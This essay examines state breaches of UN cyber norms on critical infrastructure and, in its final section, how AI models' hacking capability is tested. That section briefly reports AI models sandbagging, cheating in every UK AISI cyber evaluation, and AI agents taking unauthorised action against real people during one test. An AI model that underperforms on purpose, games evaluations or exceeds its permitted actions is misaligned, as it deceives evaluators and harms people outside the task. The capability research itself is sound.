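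**Was there an armed conflict?** There was none between Iran and Albania.

The remaining question is whether the attack was unlawful, and on balance it was a clear breach. If Iran wanted to force Albania to stop sheltering the MEK, the case for unlawful intervention is strong, since each state has the right to decide whom to admit. If Iran only wanted revenge, the argument that it coerced Albania is weaker, and a lawyer would have to rely more on Albania's sovereignty. Iran could not easily have called the operation a countermeasure, because it would have had to admit responsibility and show that Albania had broken the law first.

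On 7 September Albania cut diplomatic relations with Iran and gave Iranian embassy staff 24 hours to leave. Axios (2022) reported that no country had previously cut relations over a cyberattack. In his statement, Rama accused Iran of state-sponsored aggression and called Albania's response proportionate, but he did not mention the UN norms.

The same day, the White House said Iran had disregarded "norms of responsible peacetime State behavior in cyberspace", including one on refraining from damaging critical infrastructure that serves the public. This summary adds the word "peacetime" to the norm the experts adopted and leaves out their condition that the operation must be contrary to international law. In effect, the United States applied the norm it had proposed in 2015.

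Other allies were more cautious. In NATO's *Statement by the North Atlantic Council Concerning the Malicious Cyber Activities* (2022), members condemn the attack but only "acknowledge" the statements by Albania and other allies that blamed Iran. This wording let the alliance show support without every member having to accuse Iran.

When the United States imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry, the State Department again said that Iran's attacks disregarded peacetime norms, according to Crisis Group. Anne Neuberger, a senior White House official, told Axios that attribution was an essential part of the American strategy for establishing cyber norms. Despite the public blame, Iranian hackers attacked Albania's government again that September with similar tools.

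### Poland

The attackers in the Polish case reached industrial equipment by exploiting simple security failures. At many of the wind and solar farms, they logged in to controllers with the manufacturer's default password and installed corrupted software, which made the devices restart endlessly. They deleted essential files from other devices. The farms kept generating electricity, but the companies that run the distribution grid could no longer monitor or control them remotely.

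At the large heat and power plant, which supplies almost half a million customers, the attackers sent a wiper to computers across the network, and security software blocked it. At the smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people, they shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. CERT Polska says operators reacted quickly enough to keep the heat on.

As far as the CERT Polska reports show, no member of the public lost heat or electricity. Poland still has grounds for complaint under norm (f), which covers intentional damage to infrastructure as well as interruptions to public services, because the attackers broke controllers at many sites. CERT Polska describes the operation as purely destructive and compares it to arson.

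The failed attack on the large plant would not have violated norm (f) by itself, because the norm refers to activity that damages or impairs infrastructure and does not mention attempts. If the hackers had attacked only that plant, their operation would have fallen outside the norm, whatever they intended, because good security software stopped it.

Some official accounts overstate the danger to the electricity supply. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* says that the attack could have left 500,000 people without electricity. CERT Polska gives a similar figure, but for customers who receive heat from the large plant, and says that losing the output of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish power system at the time. The attack was still serious because it took place during snowstorms and freezing weather.

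The attack is a clear breach. CERT Polska and the security companies named different groups, but both groups are Russian, so the disagreement does not affect this judgment. Poland was also not a party to the war in Ukraine. As in Albania, the legal argument depends partly on sovereignty, and destroying equipment inside another country is one of the clearest violations for governments that accept sovereignty as a rule.

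When governments assigned blame, they cited the norms only in general terms or not at all. The Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) refers to actions that violated international law and "established norms of responsible state behaviour". The EU statement urges all states, including Russia, to adhere to the UN framework. Britain called the attack reckless and irresponsible but did not mention the UN norms or international law.

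A week later, the European Union's *EU Statement* (2026) at the United Nations was more specific. It describes the use of proxies as contrary to the norms on a state's territory and on targeting other countries' critical infrastructure, and refers to the July accusations against Russia. However, the complaint was about Russia's whole network of hackers and companies and did not examine the Polish attack point by point.

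### Three arguable cases

Hackers disabled modems on Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The attack cut off remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, but they kept generating power. Britain blamed Russia that May and said the main target was probably the Ukrainian military. The EU said the attack went against what all UN members, including Russia, expect of responsible states.

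Ukraine's armed forces used the network, so Russia can plausibly argue that it was a lawful military target. But other customers across Europe also lost service. It is unclear whether norm (f) covers the harm to them, because it is uncertain whether impairment has to be intentional and whether the attackers could have foreseen such widespread disruption. In its *Statement of Germany in the UN Security Council Arria-formula meeting* (2023), Germany's Mission to the UN complained that cyberattacks had spread from Ukraine into other European networks.

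The attack on Iran's petrol stations disrupted ordinary people's lives more than several better-known attacks did. It disabled the system that drivers used to buy subsidised fuel, and queues formed across the country. Microsoft notes that messages in the attack included a telephone number for the Supreme Leader's office. Predatory Sparrow claimed responsibility. Iran's civil defence chief said he believed Israel and the United States were behind the attack, though investigators could not yet prove this forensically.

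If either state was responsible, there is a strong case that the attack breached the norms. But the public evidence is much weaker than in the Albanian case. Iran also has fewer allies willing to support an accusation, which makes its attributions appear less convincing even when the technical evidence is equally good.

In April 2025, hackers opened a valve at a Norwegian dam and changed the flow of water, but nobody was hurt. Newsday reports that Norwegian authorities linked the hack to Russia. It also reports that Danish authorities made a statement about an attack on a water utility, and that Swedish authorities blamed an attack on a heating plant on a pro-Russian group with links to Russia's security services. The group's links may involve orders, money or only tolerance. If Russia ordered the attack on the dam, norm (f) could apply, though the harm was slight. If Russia knew about the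 group and did nothing, norm (c) fits better.

### Volt Typhoon and other exclusions

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of Chinese state hackers who entered American communications, energy, transport and water networks. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University told the Security Council meeting in May 2023 that the aim appeared to be espionage, though others feared that the hackers could use the access for attacks later. In February 2024 American agencies said that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years and was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis.

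Interface considers the campaign more aggressive than political espionage but below armed conflict. The case fails the second question because norm (f) does not clearly cover prepositioning and there was no known damage or loss of service. It is probably the most dangerous of the eight. The Norwegian case comes closer to a breach, even though a coordinated attack on American power and water systems during a war could do far more harm than the hackers did there with one valve.

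In February 2018, the United States and Britain blamed the Russian military for NotPetya and called the attack reckless. Neither government's statement described it as a breach of the UN norms.

The table omits a power cut in Caracas in January 2026 because its cause is uncertain. Much of the city lost power during the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump credited American "expertise" that day but did not say whether hackers were responsible. The operation also included air strikes, which can cut power.

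### What incident counts include

Eight cases cannot show how common such attacks are. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council meeting that publicly reported state-sponsored incidents had increased fifteenfold between 2005 and 2020. That figure does not measure how often states breached norm (f), because it includes espionage and some of the increase presumably reflects better detection and more willingness to publish.

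National figures have the same limitation. British officials believe hostile states were behind about 75% of the incidents involving critical national infrastructure in the year to May 2026, according to Holyrood's *UK sanctions destructive Russian cyber hackers targeting critical services*. An incident here may be an intrusion that never affected a service.

The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), which a group of research institutes maintains, is more useful for applying the norm. It uses public reports to record details such as the type of target, the suspected attacker, who made the attribution and how governments responded. Researchers can use it to separate disruption from data theft, but it cannot include attacks that victims have kept secret. Until August 2026, for example, anyone relying on public reports would have missed the stopped turbine at the smaller Polish plant.

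The number of attacks also depends on what counts as one incident. The Polish operation hit at least 30 farms, two heat and power plants and a manufacturing company, so it could be counted as one incident or as at least 33. Western governments and companies publish many of the best-documented attributions, which makes operations by Russia, China and Iran easier to find than operations against them.

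Four of the eight cases are clear breaches of norm (f): the two attacks on Ukraine's grid and those on Albania and Poland. Three are arguable, and Volt Typhoon is outside the norm. No international court has ruled on any of the cases, so none would be a clear breach if the standard were an authoritative finding that the operation was unlawful.

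## Have the norms changed what states do?

Four clear breaches show that norm (f) does not always protect critical infrastructure. They do not show that the norms have no effect, any more than burglaries show that laws against burglary have none. A norm could make a difference in any of four ways:

- A government gives up an operation that it would otherwise have carried out.
- It goes ahead but changes its methods, for instance by sparing emergency services.
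- Other governments use the norm to criticise or punish it afterwards.
- Governments improve their own defences and their arrangements for handling incidents.

The evidence of the norms' effects is best for how states assign blame for cyber operations and defend against them, because governments do much of both in public. Restraint is harder to detect, because an operation that a government decides not to carry out leaves almost no trace.

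### The 2015 agreement on commercial theft

The most-studied case of possible restraint concerns commercial theft, which none of the eleven norms covers. On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not steal intellectual property by hacking, or knowingly help others do so, to give their companies an advantage. Each side remained free to spy for national security. China made a similar deal with Britain a month later, and the G20 countries accepted the same norm that November, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *US-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*.

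*Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye, counted successful break-ins by 72 groups that the company believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. It found 262 between early 2013 and mid-2016, including 182 on American networks. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016), the monthly count from the same research fell from just over 70 in September 2013 to 10 at the beginning of September 2015. That fall of about 86% came before the two presidents made their agreement.

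FireEye suggests that China may have arranged a final dip to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit, but the decline had begun in earnest more than a year earlier. The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West*, a later account from FireEye's side, is more compatible with the agreement having had an effect. It counts about two dozen active operations around the time of the agreement and a handful by 2017, but still describes the agreement as having "locked in" an existing trend.

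FireEye sold protection against Chinese hackers, so it had no commercial reason to invent a decline. When it announced in August 2016 that it would lay off about a tenth of its staff, its executives blamed the fall in Chinese hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) also testified that Chinese hacking had declined.

But FireEye could see only some break-ins, mainly on its customers' networks, and it counted all kinds. The agreement forbids theft only when the purpose is to help companies, and an outsider often can't tell why something was stolen. In one case that continued until March 2016, hackers in an American technology company's network gathered files on navigation software, which could have been useful to an army or a manufacturer.

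Researchers and officials have proposed several causes for the fall, and more than one may be right.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Xi wanted control of the army's hackers | His military reforms and anti-corruption campaign were under way before the agreement, and some hackers moonlighted for companies | American pressure was growing over the same period |
| American pressure | The steady decline began soon after prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers in May 2014 | Xi's reforms were happening at the same time |
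| Hackers became harder to detect | American officials described Chinese operations as fewer but more focused | Nobody can count operations that went unnoticed |
| Hackers moved to other targets | Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reported that Chinese hacking of Russian defence, nuclear and aviation companies nearly tripled in early 2016 | Most of the fall came earlier |
| The agreement itself | Activity stayed low afterwards | Most of the fall came earlier |

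James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping the agreement because it wanted to modernise its army and reduce corruption. Lawfare similarly attributes what FireEye found mainly to Xi's reforms and partly to American exposure of the hackers.

The timing counts against the presidents' agreement more than against the norm. American officials had been telling China for years that stealing for companies was different from ordinary spying, and the 2014 charges were an attempt to enforce that distinction. If the charges influenced Beijing, the norm had an effect before China accepted it, though only when backed by the threat of punishment. That threat grew in the weeks before Xi's visit, when newspapers reported that Washington was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies.

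China also gave up little. It had never admitted to commercial theft, as The Cipher Brief's *The U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* points out, so agreeing to stop was not embarrassing. The Washington Post reported that China had arrested some hackers before the summit. But the US government did not confirm the arrests, and outside experts thought the hackers had supplied the army with malware and were not its own operators, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments 2015*.

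American officials later concluded that the restraint had not lasted. In March 2018 the U.S. Trade Representative reported that Chinese hackers were still breaking into American companies for commercial gain. That November Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China was well outside the bounds of the agreement. In December prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers over a campaign that allegedly ran from 2006 to 2018 with help from China's Ministry of State Security, so some of the theft may never have stopped.

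The Trade Representative's report was also the legal basis for tariffs on Chinese goods, so the administration had a reason to find violations. Overall, a clear rule and a credible threat probably helped reduce one kind of hacking for two or three years, when Xi had his own reasons to reduce it.

### Why the lack of catastrophes proves little

No cyberattack is publicly known to have cut off a country's power for weeks or killed large numbers of people. Norms might be part of the reason, but so might fear of retaliation, technical difficulty or the limited military value of such attacks.

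The cases since 2015 contain some evidence for each of the other three explanations. Volt Typhoon's hackers kept their access to American networks for years without causing any known disruption, as one would expect if China feared retaliation or was saving the access for a war. A coding error in Albania and security software in Poland stopped attackers from doing more damage. Russia has bombed Ukraine's power stations, which take far longer to repair than it took Ukrainian engineers to close circuit breakers by hand after the 2015 cyberattack.

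Several of these reasons can affect one decision. The New York Times reported in 2011 that American officials had considered a cyberattack on Libya's air defences at the start of that year's air campaign. Some worried about setting a precedent for Russia and China, while others doubted that hackers could prepare the attack in time. The United States used conventional weapons instead. The UN experts agreed on their list of norms four years later, so a government may worry about precedent even without a written norm.

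Ruhl, Hollis and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Cyberspace and Geopolitics* that secrecy makes it impossible to measure how well states follow the norms, so nobody can reliably separate norms that describe real expectations from those that are only aspirations. They drew on discussions among about three dozen officials, company representatives and researchers at an October 2019 workshop on cyber norms. They think states seem to refrain from tampering with financial data, but call the norm against attacking critical infrastructure "more tenuous". Even the financial example is ambiguous, because a government whose economy depends on trusted bank records has a selfish reason to protect them.

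Suppose state A plans ten attacks on foreign power grids and cancels eight of them because of norm (f). State B plans two and carries out both. Outsiders see two attacks by each state, though the norm stopped 80% of A's attacks and none of B's. To calculate how often a norm works, researchers would need to know how many attacks governments considered, and governments keep that secret even when they follow the norm.

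The norms limit what states do because what they can do is hard to measure, but the norms' effect on conduct is hard to measure too. Investigators can measure a blackout's effects only if it happens, so they have no effects to measure when a state cancels a cyberattack that would have caused one.

Researchers could test the infrastructure norm by comparing attacks on critical systems with attacks on similar systems that no norm protects. If the norm works, attacks on critical systems should become relatively rarer. But some national lists of critical infrastructure are so broad that they leave few unprotected systems to compare. Ruhl and colleagues recommend studying one norm at a time. Such studies would be most convincing if governments eventually released records of operations they had rejected.

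### Limits that attackers set themselves

Some attackers have announced limits of their own. In December 2023 Predatory Sparrow claimed another attack on Iran's petrol stations. It said it had warned the emergency services beforehand and deliberately left some stations working. The same year, Britain's National Cyber Force, which carries out the country's offensive operations, published principles under which operations should be accountable, precise and calibrated.

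These statements show that some attackers want to seem careful, but they are weak evidence that the UN norms made them careful. Predatory Sparrow did not mention the norms and presumably intended its attack to cause queues for petrol. Criminals who have never accepted a UN norm make similar promises. At least two ransomware gangs said in March 2020 that they would spare hospitals during the pandemic, and gangs have an obvious interest in avoiding extra attention from the police.

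Attackers' conduct is better evidence than their announcements. In 2020 Russian hackers hid malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds, giving them access to thousands of networks, but they entered only a small, chosen fraction. Brent's *Geopolitics keeps overruling cyber norms, so what's the alternative?* quotes a description of this operation as "highly targeted and even quite responsible". In early 2021, by contrast, Chinese hackers who exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software broke into every server they could and left openings that other intruders could use.

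The Russians had another reason to be selective, since every extra victim raises the risk of discovery. Michael Chertoff, a former American secretary of homeland security, suspected something similar in China after 2014. He thought leaders had told their hackers to keep stealing what was valuable but to be less obvious about it. If a norm leads states to hide their theft better, it has changed their behaviour, though perhaps not in the way its supporters intended.

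Brent, who has worked on cyber policy at NATO, thinks governments should aim for this kind of change directly. She proposes "technical norms", under which rivals accept that they will keep hacking one another but agree to test their tools thoroughly and limit how far they can spread. These norms would address recklessness, which norm (f) does not mention. Inspectors could not check the testing, but investigators could often tell from recovered code whether its makers had limited its spread.

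### Blame and sanctions

In the 2025 United Nations report, states said the norms allow the international community to assess how states behave. This is the easiest effect to document because governments publish their accusations, as they did over the cyberattacks on Albania and Poland.

This use of the norms has grown since 2015. In September 2019 the United States and 26 other countries issued a joint statement supporting the UN framework. By then, according to Ruhl and colleagues, states had called out violations in only a few of the worst cases and had imposed real consequences even less often.

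The EU imposed its first sanctions for cyberattacks in July 2020, on six people and three organisations it blamed for operations including NotPetya. Britain and the EU imposed further sanctions on Russian networks in July 2026.

There is little evidence that such penalties change what hackers do next. Iranian hackers attacked Albania again in September 2022, the same month the United States imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry. Sanctions usually freeze assets and restrict travel, which matters little to an intelligence officer who keeps no money abroad. The sanctions Washington was considering in 2015 would have hit Chinese companies with business in America, so they may have worked better as a threat.

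Penalties can also create the wrong incentive. Brent notes that the United States punished Russia more heavily for the selective SolarWinds operation than China for the indiscriminate Exchange operation. Both countries faced public blame, but only the Russian case led to a new executive order. Washington had many other disputes with Moscow, and Brent accepts that geopolitics will always come first, but an attacker who looked only at the penalties would still have little reason to be careful.

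### Contacts, checklists and legal positions

The most concrete result of the UN talks is a directory that governments can use to contact each other during a cyber incident. When it opened in May 2024, 92 countries had nominated contacts, according to Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security*. UNIDIR's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025) reports that more than 120 countries, over three-fifths of the UN's members, had joined by October 2025.

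Every six months the UN secretariat sends the contacts a test message it calls a "ping". According to Digital Watch, a UN official described the December 2024 test as a success. In March 2025 the second working group also ran exercises in which diplomats and technical staff practised using the directory. This is an improvement on a decade earlier, when phones went unanswered. But a test message is easy to answer, and a government whose own hackers are behind an attack may reply promptly and deny involvement.

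Work on the norms themselves is less advanced. The checklist for carrying them out has been in draft since 2024. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations told delegates in July 2025 that half of all countries had not designated their critical infrastructure sectors. A government that has not done this will struggle to know which systems to protect under norm (g) or to tell other states which ones it expects them to leave alone.

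Few governments have explained how they think international law applies, either. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, reports that 37 states have published positions, about a fifth of the UN's members. More countries have taken some part through collective positions issued by the African Union and the EU. The missing positions matter because norm (f) covers only operations that violate the attacker's legal obligations, and a state that has never said what it thinks its obligations are can wait until after an attack to decide.

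A state can publish a position and still act against it. In 2020 Iran's armed forces declared that unlawful intrusion into another state's computer systems may violate its sovereignty. Two years later, Iranian hackers wiped computers belonging to the Albanian government. Albania could at least use the declaration to argue that the attack was unlawful under Iran's own view of the law.

It is also hard to know how much of this activity the norms caused. A government that has lost hospital records to ransomware has reason to improve its defences even without the norms. The directory is the clearest exception, since governments created it through the UN talks and it would probably not exist in its present form without them.

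Both of the Global Mechanism's thematic groups will discuss critical infrastructure when they meet this month. UNIDIR lists their subjects as new threats to that infrastructure and the basic capacities countries need to protect it.

### Disagreement about what norms are for

Martha Finnemore, a political scientist, and Duncan Hollis, a law professor, set out the main case for building norms in *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (2016). They define a norm as a shared expectation about how a particular group should behave, and they treat a written list of norms as an early step in a long process. Governments may come to follow a norm because they gain from it, because others persuade them or because they want to belong to a group that follows it. In later work, Finnemore and Hollis argue that accusations can help build norms by making expectations explicit.

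On this view, whether a norm has failed depends on how others react to a breach and whether the attacker denies or defends it, not on the breach alone. Russia, Iran and China have publicly denied the attacks discussed earlier, which suggests that they see some disadvantage in admitting them. But a government would also deny an attack to avoid retaliation, even without a norm. The theory's weakness is that it allows for many breaches, so it is hard to say how many would count against it. The 2020 paper that Hollis co-wrote with Ruhl acknowledges that the evidence needed to settle the matter is missing.

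Critics argue that norms restrain only governments that would have behaved well anyway. James Van de Velde, who worked on American arms control negotiations with the Soviet Union, makes this argument in The Cipher Brief's *Why Cyber Norms are Dumb and Serve Russian Interests*. He writes that Russia can secretly place malware in American infrastructure and deny it, and the United States may not notice, or may keep quiet to protect its sources. Cautious American lawyers would stop the United States from doing the same, and might even block espionage, which uses similar-looking tools.

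Volt Typhoon supports part of this argument, since Chinese hackers secretly gained the access that Van de Velde feared, though norm (f) does not clearly forbid it. The prediction about American lawyers has less support, because the Pentagon adopted its more aggressive strategy in 2018, three years after the United States accepted the norms. Van de Velde also says that damaging infrastructure in peacetime is already illegal. If so, the norm places no new limit on governments that obey the law.

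Eneken Tikk and Mika Kerttunen advised the Estonian and Finnish experts in the UN groups. In *Parabasis* (2018), they describe a stalemate between governments that want a treaty and governments that think existing law is enough. They argue that the expert groups never had a real chance of dealing with the hardest security questions, so the breakdown of 2017 was no disaster. They worry more about reports that combine carefully worded agreement on those questions with soft recommendations. But they think the recommendations would solve most cybersecurity problems if governments carried them out.

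By that standard, an unfinished checklist is more worrying than the lack of a treaty. Tikk and Kerttunen did not expect a stronger UN institution soon. Governments did not agree on one until 2025, and the new forum has not ended the stalemate.

Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, American strategists who developed the idea of persistent engagement, expect limits to come from what states actually do. They argue that states compete constantly in cyberspace below the level of armed conflict, and that each learns what the other will tolerate through repeated moves and responses. They call this tacit bargaining. A state that holds back while its rivals operate freely would therefore have little influence on the limits.

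The theory fits how governments usually treat ordinary espionage, which they complain about but expect. It also fits the fall in Chinese commercial theft, which came before the formal agreement, as American pressure grew. But tacit bargaining requires each side to understand the other's moves, and a state that finds an intruder in its power grid may not know whether the intruder is spying, preparing for war or trying to show where the limit lies.

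## Can the cyber capability of AI be measured?

The second step of the measurement argument is that cyber capability has no unit. Tests of AI models don't supply one for the UN norms, because the norms are about states, and a state's ability to do harm depends on much more than the model it uses. The tests do allow models to be compared. Several organisations now run the same hacking tests on rival models and publish the results as numbers, so a government could write a limit on models in those numbers.

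### How testers score a model

The simplest test is a single hacking task. In a "capture the flag" challenge, testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a system with a weakness, and the model has to exploit the weakness to retrieve the flag. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has 96 narrow tasks, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 of them, at four levels of difficulty. Eighteen of the 70 require only a technical background, while eight are for people with at least ten years' experience in cybersecurity.

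A cyber range is a larger test in which the model has to attack a simulated network from start to finish. In a range called "The Last Ones", the model starts with a foothold in a corporate network of about 20 machines and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Testers record how many steps the model completes on average and how often it reaches the end.

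In both kinds of test, the model works through a scaffold, which is software that runs the model's commands and returns the results. Testers also cap the number of tokens (fragments of text) the model can read and write, which limits how long the model can keep trying.

### What a time horizon of 16 minutes means

A third measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model can complete. UK AISI estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the American company Anthropic, at 80% reliability. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the method:

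1. Testers gave each narrow task a length, the time a human expert would need. They timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.
2. They ran the model on the tasks, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens for each.
3. From its success rates, they estimated the length of task at which it would succeed four times out of five.

The score shows only that Sonnet 4.5, with the same scaffold and cap, would probably succeed 80% of the time on tasks that resemble those in the test and take an expert 16 minutes, and that it would do better on them than a model with a horizon of eight minutes.

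The 16 minutes in the score is how long the task takes a human expert, not how long the model works. The score also does not mean that the model could break into four out of five companies, because 16 minutes of expert work is a small part of most attacks. The institute also warns that models fail at some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard.

Time horizons are most useful for tracking change. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this estimate to 4.7 months. A horizon of 16 minutes would grow in a year to about 45 minutes at the first rate and about an hour and a half at the second.

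### Results from 2026

Two models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. UK AISI could not say exactly how much better, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Without the token cap, the newest models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a time horizon.

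The ranges were harder. A later version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3. That version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

In July the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) reports that it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the range once in ten attempts. The testers also gave it 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The best American models turned about 20 of these into exploits that could run any code the attacker chose, the most serious outcome.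 Kimi K3 did this with none of them.

Developers publish their own results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model scored only modestly above Mythos Preview on cyber tasks. The American research group Epoch AI collects figures from Anthropic and other developers in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). On a set of complete attack scenarios from the security company Irregular, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2% and the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 in 16.6%.

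Epoch AI combines about 15 such tests into one index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give these scores and caution that some rest on only a few tests:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Can anyone download it? | Cyber index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | No | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 | August | Yes | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | No | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April, to selected users | No | 165 |
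| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | By October | No | 171 |

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is an "open-weight" model, meaning that Z.ai has published its weights (the numbers that training produces) so anyone can run and modify it. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that its cyber capability matched that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier.

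In July, UK AISI put the gap for earlier open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap may not have widened since then, because UK AISI compares release dates, while Epoch appears to count back from October to March or April. GLM-5.3 was only four or five months behind when counted from its release in August.

### Equal scores and unequal models

A limit based on test scores would need models with the same score to be about equally dangerous. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test called CyberGym and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, so a cap based on CyberGym would have treated GLM-5.3 as more dangerous. But on ExploitBench, the test with the Chrome flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. CyberGym only requires a model to make a program crash, while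 the later stages of ExploitBench require it to take control.

Combining test scores hides such differences. The American defence contractor Booz Allen (2026) publishes a "Cyber Weapon Index", which averages a model's scores for finding flaws and for completing an intrusion. A model that scored 90 for finding flaws and 10 for intrusions would get the same 50 as a model that scored 50 for each, though the first would mostly suit a software company looking for its own mistakes and the second could do more of an attacker's work.

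CAISI's scale has a more exact meaning. An extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance to about 91%. But the scale measures success at the testers' tasks. Converting a score into hours without electricity would require knowing how closely those tasks resemble an attack on a particular grid.

### What the scores leave out

A model's score depends partly on its scaffold, the software around it, and on how many tokens it can use. UK AISI uses a simple scaffold and a low token limit in its narrow tests so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. Its cyber range tests allow 100 million tokens, 40 times as many, and it expects that recent models would do even better with more. An attacker with a larger budget and better software could therefore get more out of a model than its published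 score suggests.

What a model can do also depends on who is using it. In these tests the model works alone, but a skilled hacker could choose a better target or correct the model when it goes wrong. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk". The point is sound, although the company benefits from alarm because it sells cyber services to governments.

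Other omissions make models look more dangerous than they are. The ranges start after the intruder has already got in, and their designers include a path to the end. A real attacker has to find a way into a chosen target, which may not have an easy way in. The ranges also have no live defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The lack of defenders affects what a low success rate means. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts. If every attempt had the same 10% chance and failures had no consequences, an attacker who tried 22 times would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. On a defended network, the early failures might alert the staff, who could lock the attacker out before the later attempts.

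Epoch AI finds that tests also tend to become too easy within one to three years, after which a better model can no longer get a noticeably better score. By June 2026 no public test of finding flaws in source code was hard enough to distinguish between the best models. A treaty that named a particular test would need a procedure for replacing it, and governments would have to agree on each replacement and on where to set the new limit.

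Models may also perform worse in a test than they could, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI has studied ten methods for detecting it. The problem would be more serious under a legal limit, because a developer could submit a weakened version or train the model to fail when it recognised a test. Volkswagen similarly programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions only during tests.

Cheating raises scores. UK AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the same problem in Irregular's tests of that model. Because other errors lower scores, testers cannot simply add a safety margin in one direction.

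More realistic tests would help, but they carry risks. UK AISI gives some models access to the open internet and switches off some of their safety filters. On 28 July 2026, its staff noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

### A model, an operation and a state

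Much of the confusion about measuring AI's cyber capability comes from using one word for three different things.

| What is measured | A measure that exists | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Tasks solved, steps completed or time horizon | Anyone with access to the model |
| An operation | Damage done, such as the number of homes without power and for how long | The victim and its investigators, afterwards |
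| A state | Intelligence estimates, such as how long it could disrupt a pipeline | Almost nobody outside the agencies that make them |

In the earlier example of a cap on exploits, state A held 500 and state B held 20, but only B had access to a foreign power grid. If both download GLM-5.3, their models have identical scores, but still only B can black out a million homes tomorrow.

The model may help A to catch up. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, October 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. At that price, a state can make more exploits when it needs them, so the number it holds is an even poorer measure of its capability than before. An estimate of A's capability would have to include how many copies of the model A can run, how good its operators are, and any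 secret models of its own.

Borghard and Lonergan doubted that a treaty could limit hackers' skill, but outsiders can test an AI model's skill, and its developer can withhold the model. The lack of a unit for measuring cyber capability is therefore a weaker objection to limits on models than to limits on states' arsenals.

### Limits on AI models that already exist

Developers and governments have begun to set capability limits for AI models.

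AI developers usually base their limits on a written framework that sets out which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. They test each new model against these thresholds before releasing it. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that firms must weigh the benefits to defenders, since many of the same capabilities help both attackers and defenders. These thresholds can combine test scores with expert judgement, so they do not depend on one agreed number. But the developer usually sets the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it, and rival governments would probably not accept that arrangement in a treaty.

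The best-known case is Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release and gave the model to selected organisations through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could repair their software first. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself, and reports that participants in the programme found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

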